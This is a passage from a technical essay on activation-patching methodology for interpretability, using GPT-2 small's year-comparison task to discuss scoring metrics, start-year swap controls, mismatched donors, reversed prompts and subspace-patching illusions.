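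Head 9.1 appears in every search that covered heads, and both studies that looked inside the MLP layers found relevant units in the later layers. Otherwise, the agreement is limited. Head 8.11 is in the first two lists, but *Beyond Patching* classes it as specific to naming the country of a capital city. The head's directions raised the logit difference by 0.40 on that task and by only 0.09 on years.

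Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Hanna and colleagues inserted corrupted activations into a clean run, while Zhang and Nanda did the reverse. On this task, the two directions produce only moderately similar rankings of heads. *Beyond Patching* looks for components that distinguish one task from others, so it can miss a head that carries the start year if that head also carries other facts.

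The circuits can have these differences and still score similarly because the 2023 circuit has more connections than it needs. If half of them can be removed without hurting performance, two circuits can omit different connections and perform equally well. A fairer comparison would take the same number of heads from each method, keep all MLP layers active, and compute the set log-odds on the same prompts with the same replacement activations.

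## Controls that show what an accepted answer depends on

A high score on the accepted set doesn't show that the model used the start year. Suppose a third denoising patch in the running example, patch C, gives 0.96 of the probability to 70 and 0.01 to each of 05, 55, 61 and 65. Since 70 is later than 60, the probability difference is 0.96, above the clean run's 0.90. The normalised effect is 1.04 on probability difference and 1.22 on set log-odds, so patch C scores higher than patch A on both. But if the component favours 70 whatever the start year, the model would also answer 70 for a war that began in 1780, and almost every answer would be wrong.

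A patch changes the output only if the component's activation differs between the two prompts, so this component must respond to some difference between 1760 and 1701. It may respond only to 01, which GPT-2 small treats unusually. A component that favours 70 for every ordinary start year and switches off for 01 would produce patch C's result.

Under KL divergence, patch C's normalised effect is −0.30, which means its output is further from the clean run's than the corrupted output was. Almost all of that distance (1.80 of 1.81) comes from how the patch divides probability among the right years. The negative score is a warning, but it doesn't identify the fault, because a patch that used the start year correctly but predicted much shorter or longer wars could get the same score.

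Real models' answers can also change a great deal while remaining valid. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked models for a number in a given range, so any number in it was correct. With the range 1 to 40, they set a single neuron to zero and sampled replies to 16 to 20 new wordings, depending on the model. The share of replies that were 17 rose from 0.02 to 0.77 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.15 to 0.95 in Qwen3-8B. An acceptance rate would miss this shift because it scores all numbers in the range equally. In another experiment, an edit to the same neuron in Qwen3-4B changed the answer from 17 to 15. A score based on the first token would also have missed this change, because both answers begin with the token "1".

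### What cutoff sharpness measures

For start year $s$, the cutoff sharpness that Hanna and colleagues used to check for constant answers is

$$C(s) = p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}.$$

Averaged over start years, this measure has a low ceiling for any model that ignores the prompt. Such a model has one fixed distribution, so most years appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel:

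$$\frac{1}{97}\sum_{s=2}^{98} C(s) = \frac{p_{98} + p_{99} - p_1 - p_2}{97} \le \frac{1}{97}.$$

A constant output therefore averages at most 1.0 per cent, whether that output is 70, 99 or a mixture. GPT-2 small's 6.0 per cent is well above that.

A low cutoff sharpness is harder to interpret, because a model can compare years correctly and still have a soft cutoff. If a model spread its probability evenly over the 39 years after 60, its probability difference would be 1, the maximum, but its cutoff sharpness would be only 0.026. Averaged over all start years, its cutoff sharpness would be 5.3 per cent, close to GPT-2 small's result. More than a third of that average comes from the three latest start years, which leave only one to three right answers. A model that put all its probability on end years at least five years after the start would also compare correctly, but its cutoff sharpness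 would be zero for most start years.

A high cutoff sharpness doesn't show that a model is comparing years either. A model that always added one to the start year would score 1 on both cutoff sharpness and probability difference. GPT-2 small does something like this on other prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that after "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it often predicts the last number plus one (04) instead of continuing the pattern (05). They also say that cutoff sharpness has no intrinsic connection to greater-than. In their circuit tests, it moved in the opposite direction to the probability difference.

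| Version | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81.7% | 6.0% |
| Circuit of heads and late MLP layers | 72.7% | 8% |
| Circuit extended back to the input | 71.5% | 10.5% |

On a single prompt, cutoff sharpness is also close to a fixed-token score. The running example has no candidate 59, so its cutoff sharpness is just the probability of 61. Patch A then gets a normalised effect of 4.50, while B and C both get −0.40. Cutoff sharpness works better as a check on output across many start years than as the score for a search.

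### Moving the boundary with a swap

A more direct test inserts an activation from a prompt with one ordinary start year into a prompt with another. For example, the recipient prompt might have start year 60 and the donor prompt start year 20. End years up to 20 are then wrong for both prompts, those from 21 to 60 are right only for the donor, and those from 61 to 99 are right for both. If the component carries the start year, the patch should make the middle band more likely and leave the lowest band unchanged. If the inserted activation only pushes the model towards small numbers, both bands should become more likely.

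The table gives invented totals for three such patches. The fifth column is the usual probability difference for "later than 60". The last column is the normalised effect on a boundary score, $\log[P(21\text{–}60)/P(00\text{–}20)]$, where 0 means no change from the recipient and 1 means full agreement with the donor.

| Run | 00–20 | 21–60 | 61–99 | Probability difference | Boundary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
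| Recipient, start year 60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Donor, start year 20 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.44 | 1 |
| Patch that transfers the start year | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.94 |
| Patch that favours small numbers | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| Patch that flattens the output | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 0.08 |

All three patches reduce the probability difference by similar amounts, so a researcher who looked only at that column would call all three components important for the comparison. The boundary score distinguishes them, but it can also rise when the only change is that the lowest band shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002, so the researcher should check that the middle band has gained probability.

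*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, applies the same principle to its state swaps. If the inserted state represents $e$ and the recipient prompt still calls for operation $r$, the patched model should produce $r(e)$. The study compares the patched output with this prediction, and where appropriate with the recipient's original target, to tell whether the swap transferred the value or just damaged the model.

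Swapping in a later start year tests whether years that are no longer correct lose probability. With a donor of 80 and a recipient of 60, these are the years from 61 to 80. Corruption with 01 can't test this. The hypothetical component in Patch C would fail both swaps, since it does the same thing for 20, 60 and 80.

Even after the swap, the component might carry the end date that the model predicts, such as "some time around 1735", without marking where valid years begin. Using several donors helps test this, because the lower edge of the favoured range should move with the donor's start year if the component marks that edge. Changing the noun also helps. If a "dynasty" donor and a "trip" donor both begin in 20, a component that carries the start year should put the lower edge in the same place for both, even if the years above it differ.

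### Testing close to the cutoff

A gap of 40 years between start years is easy to detect but tests only a coarse distinction. A model that accepts any year with a higher tens digit than the start year would pass the swap between 60 and 20. For a start year of 60, it would choose among 70 to 99, which are all correct. It would fail a swap between 61 and 68 because it treats them alike.

Models do use shortcuts like this for quantities with units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply as they became nearly equal. The researchers then fitted simple linear predictors of how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base favoured one answer over the other. The table shows the share of variance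 that two of these predictors explained for metric lengths. The nearly equal pairs are those within a factor of about 1.6.

| Predictor | All pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the two lengths | 69% | 2% |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The true ratio predicts the model's preference fairly well over all pairs because any method usually gives the right answer when the difference is large. Near the boundary, the ratio explains almost nothing, while the two crude cues still predict the preference. Interventions on directions aligned with these cues also shifted the output, so the evidence is not only correlational. Unlike the year task, this task has units, and GPT-2 small's sharp rise just after the start year is evidence against a simple tens-digit rule in the year task. But the results are still a good reason to include donors a few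 years from the recipient.

A close swap gives a weaker signal. If the donor is 55 and the recipient is 60, only the years from 56 to 60 change status, and a model that spreads its probability widely will assign little of it to those years. Averaging over many pairs with the same gap would recover some precision.

No published study appears to have run this swap between ordinary start years on the year task. Hanna and colleagues instead patched in activations from 1701. The nearest test is by Wu and colleagues, who swapped the "above the lower bound" variable in Alpaca. As a control, they searched for the variable at the token before the price, where the model could not yet have compared anything. Because Alpaca answered only "Yes" or "No", the experiment shows that the answer depends on a boundary check but doesn't show that a whole range of accepted numbers moves with it.

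Related work also suggests that a layer can represent numbers in an orderly way without the model using that representation to compare them. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) patched activations along a direction that tracks magnitude. At layer 5, this changed the output probability by 0.028, compared with 0.007 for a random direction. Late layers also had an orderly representation of magnitude, but the comparison did not depend on them. This agrees with the weak effect of removing the ordered directions in GPT-2 small.

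A component whose response depends on the difference between two quantities would be stronger evidence of a comparison. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes one in a model that must predict the end of a line of text. An attention head aligns each character count with a slightly larger line width, so it responds when the count is just short of the width. The war prompt contains only one of the two numbers, since the other is the candidate answer, so the same analysis is difficult and a lookup table from start years to later years could pass every boundary test.

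### Matched and mismatched donors

A patch may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the content of the donor's activation. It might remove a misleading signal from the recipient, in which case almost any inserted state would help. To check for this, a researcher repeats the patch with a mismatched donor, which comes from an unrelated prompt and should not supply the right answer.

Dai and colleagues did this for image-reading models on their card-selection puzzles. The recipient was a grid that contained the tempting wrong item and that the model had failed to solve. The matched donor was the same grid before it was altered. The mismatched donor was a different unaltered grid with the same number of cards, a compatible prompt length and a different solution.

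The test of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards used 99 pairs. Replacing the states at all prompt positions after the network's first block recovered 95.96 per cent of the failures with the matched donor and 0 per cent with the mismatched one. At block 24, the matched donor still recovered 87.88 per cent. At block 27, it recovered 3.03 per cent and the mismatched donor 2.02 per cent, a difference of one puzzle.

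The first of these results is almost guaranteed, because overwriting every prompt position that early is nearly the same as giving the model the donor's grid to solve. Partial replacements are more informative. At block 24, replacing only the image positions gave the matched donor an advantage of 37 percentage points, and replacing only the text positions gave it 36. Replacing both gave 88, more than their sum, so at that depth the model seems to need consistent information in both sets of positions.

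Every puzzle in this patching experiment had exactly one valid solution, so the experiment illustrates the control but does not test it on prompts with many right answers, where choosing a mismatched donor is harder. Suppose the recipient prompt starts in 1701, the matched donor starts in 1760, and the score is the total probability of the answers 61 to 99. A donor that starts in 1780 is mismatched because its start year is different. But if that year transfers perfectly, the patched model answers with years above 80, which all count as right. The matched donor would then score no higher than the mismatched one, even though the component carries the start year.

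The mismatched donor should therefore have an earlier start year, such as 30, and the researcher should check the years from 31 to 60, which only that donor makes valid. A third donor, about a pilgrimage that began in 1560, is also useful because it shares the two-digit start year with the 1760 war but has a different noun and century. If the component carries the start year in a form that later layers can use on its own, this donor should work about as well as the matched one. If this donor doesn't work as well, the patch may depend on something else in the prompt.

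### Prompts where a smaller number is right

All the tests so far use prompts that call for a later year. A model could pass them without taking any notice of the words that express the relation. Hanna and colleagues tried two templates in which the right two-digit number is smaller than the given one:

- "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17"
- "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7"

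GPT-2 small predicted larger numbers on both, using its greater-than circuit. The circuit alone preserved more than 90 per cent of the model's behaviour on these prompts. Corrupting the circuit's components with 01 improved the answers, which makes sense if the circuit favours years above whichever number it receives. Given 01, it no longer suppresses the smaller years, which are the correct answers on these prompts.

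The BC template is a less clean control than the "ended" template because it doesn't fully rule out a larger number. A dynasty that began in 750 BC could in principle last until AD 780, though this is implausible.

GPT-2 small tends to predict a larger number even when the prompt states no relation between the numbers. Given a short sequence of four-digit numbers from one century in random order, it mostly predicted a number larger than the last one. The share of smaller numbers grew with the length of the sequence and reached half at 20 numbers. The same circuit was responsible, which suggests that a larger number is something like the model's default when it continues a list of years.

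A high score on greater-than prompts does not show what a model's answer depends on. One model might infer from the words "lasted from" and "to" that the end year must be later, while another might pick a larger number whenever a sentence contains one year and the start of a second. The two could give identical probabilities on every greater-than prompt, and so get the same score on any metric computed from those probabilities. Swapping the start year would not separate them either, because both would then favour years after the new one. Telling them apart requires a prompt on which their predictions differ.

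Patching between a prompt and its reversed version would also show which components carry the direction of the relation, something a change of start year can't do. "The war started in the year 1760 and ended in the year 17" differs from its reversed version only in that "started" and "ended" are exchanged, so the year stays fixed. An answer of 65 is right for the first prompt and wrong for the second, and 55 is the opposite. The experiment needs a model that answers both prompts correctly. GPT-2 small doesn't, since it gives larger years either way, but a more capable model might.

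### Pathways that only the patch opens

Each of these controls inserts activations, which can make a model do something it doesn't do in an ordinary run. Putting the start year 20 into one head while the others still carry 60 creates a conflict that no natural prompt contains. The problem is most serious when a researcher patches only a learned direction within an activation, as in distributed alignment search.

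Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can go wrong. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the donor and the recipient, but no later part of the model reads it. The second affects the output, but it is the same on both prompts. Let the donor be $(2, 0)$, the recipient $(0, 0)$ and the output simply the second number. Replacing the whole activation gives $(2, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0. Now patch only along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

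$$(0, 0) + \left[(2, 0)\cdot v - (0, 0)\cdot v\right]v = \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1).$$

The output becomes 1. The diagonal varies because it includes the number that the rest of the model doesn't use, and it can change the output because it also includes the number that affects the output but normally stays constant. A search that rewards changes in the output can select such a direction, even though the model normally sends no information along it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

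"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" describes a case in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. A learned direction in an MLP layer seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier circuit analysis gave that layer a negligible role. The paper does not reject subspace patching, because it also reports a direction in the residual stream that held up when its connections to the rest of the circuit were checked. Its test for an illusion is to remove the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. If most of the effect disappears, the direction probably relied on a dormant pathway.

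Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. The team includes the researchers who ran the Alpaca experiment, so they were defending their own method. Their best argument is that the test can reject a sound direction. In Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. After the test removes the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8. The effect has shrunk by 80 per cent, so the test counts the direction as an illusion.

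Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. In the MLP layers, the learned directions produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6 per cent of the time. They regard that as a failure to find any structure. They add that later weights often ignore some of the variation in ordinary activations, so directions that are partly ignored are normal and can be real discoveries about the network.

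The objection to the test seems right, but in the two-number example it would still be a mistake to conclude that the model normally uses the diagonal. *Whose Effect Is It?* offers a more practical check, which is to compare the effect of patching the learned part with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output the other way. In the example, the diagonal contributes +1, the direction perpendicular to it −1, and the whole 0.

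Such excesses are common. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state. In experiments that compared the two training objectives, training the direction to match a target effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess. The paper concludes that the excess came largely from the training objective and that a larger learned effect is not, by itself, stronger evidence.

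A whole-state effect of zero could mean that two parts the model uses cancel each other, so it doesn't prove an illusion. But a researcher who wants to claim that the model normally uses the direction would need other evidence, such as what feeds the direction and what reads it. Whole-component patches, like those on the GPT-2 circuit, avoid the diagonal trick but can still create conflicts between components. One remedy is to simultaneously swap all the components that seem to carry the start year and check whether the boundary moves further and more cleanly than when only one is swapped.

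### The test each claim needs

| Claim about a component or circuit | Test | Evidence for the 2023 circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| It raises valid answers | A set score over many start years, compared with uniform and constant outputs | Good: a probability difference of 72.7% with the true start year available only through the circuit |
| It carries the start year | Swaps between ordinary start years, with both earlier and later donors, and donors that share only the start year | Indirect: the heads attend to the start year and raise its logit, but the patches came from 1701 |
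| It compares numbers | Swaps close to the cutoff, and a response that follows the difference between two numbers | Open: the late MLP layers favour later years, but a lookup table could do the same |
| The model uses it across contexts | The same patches on prices, other wordings and reversed relations | Good: it is active on several kinds of prompt, including some where it produces wrong answers |
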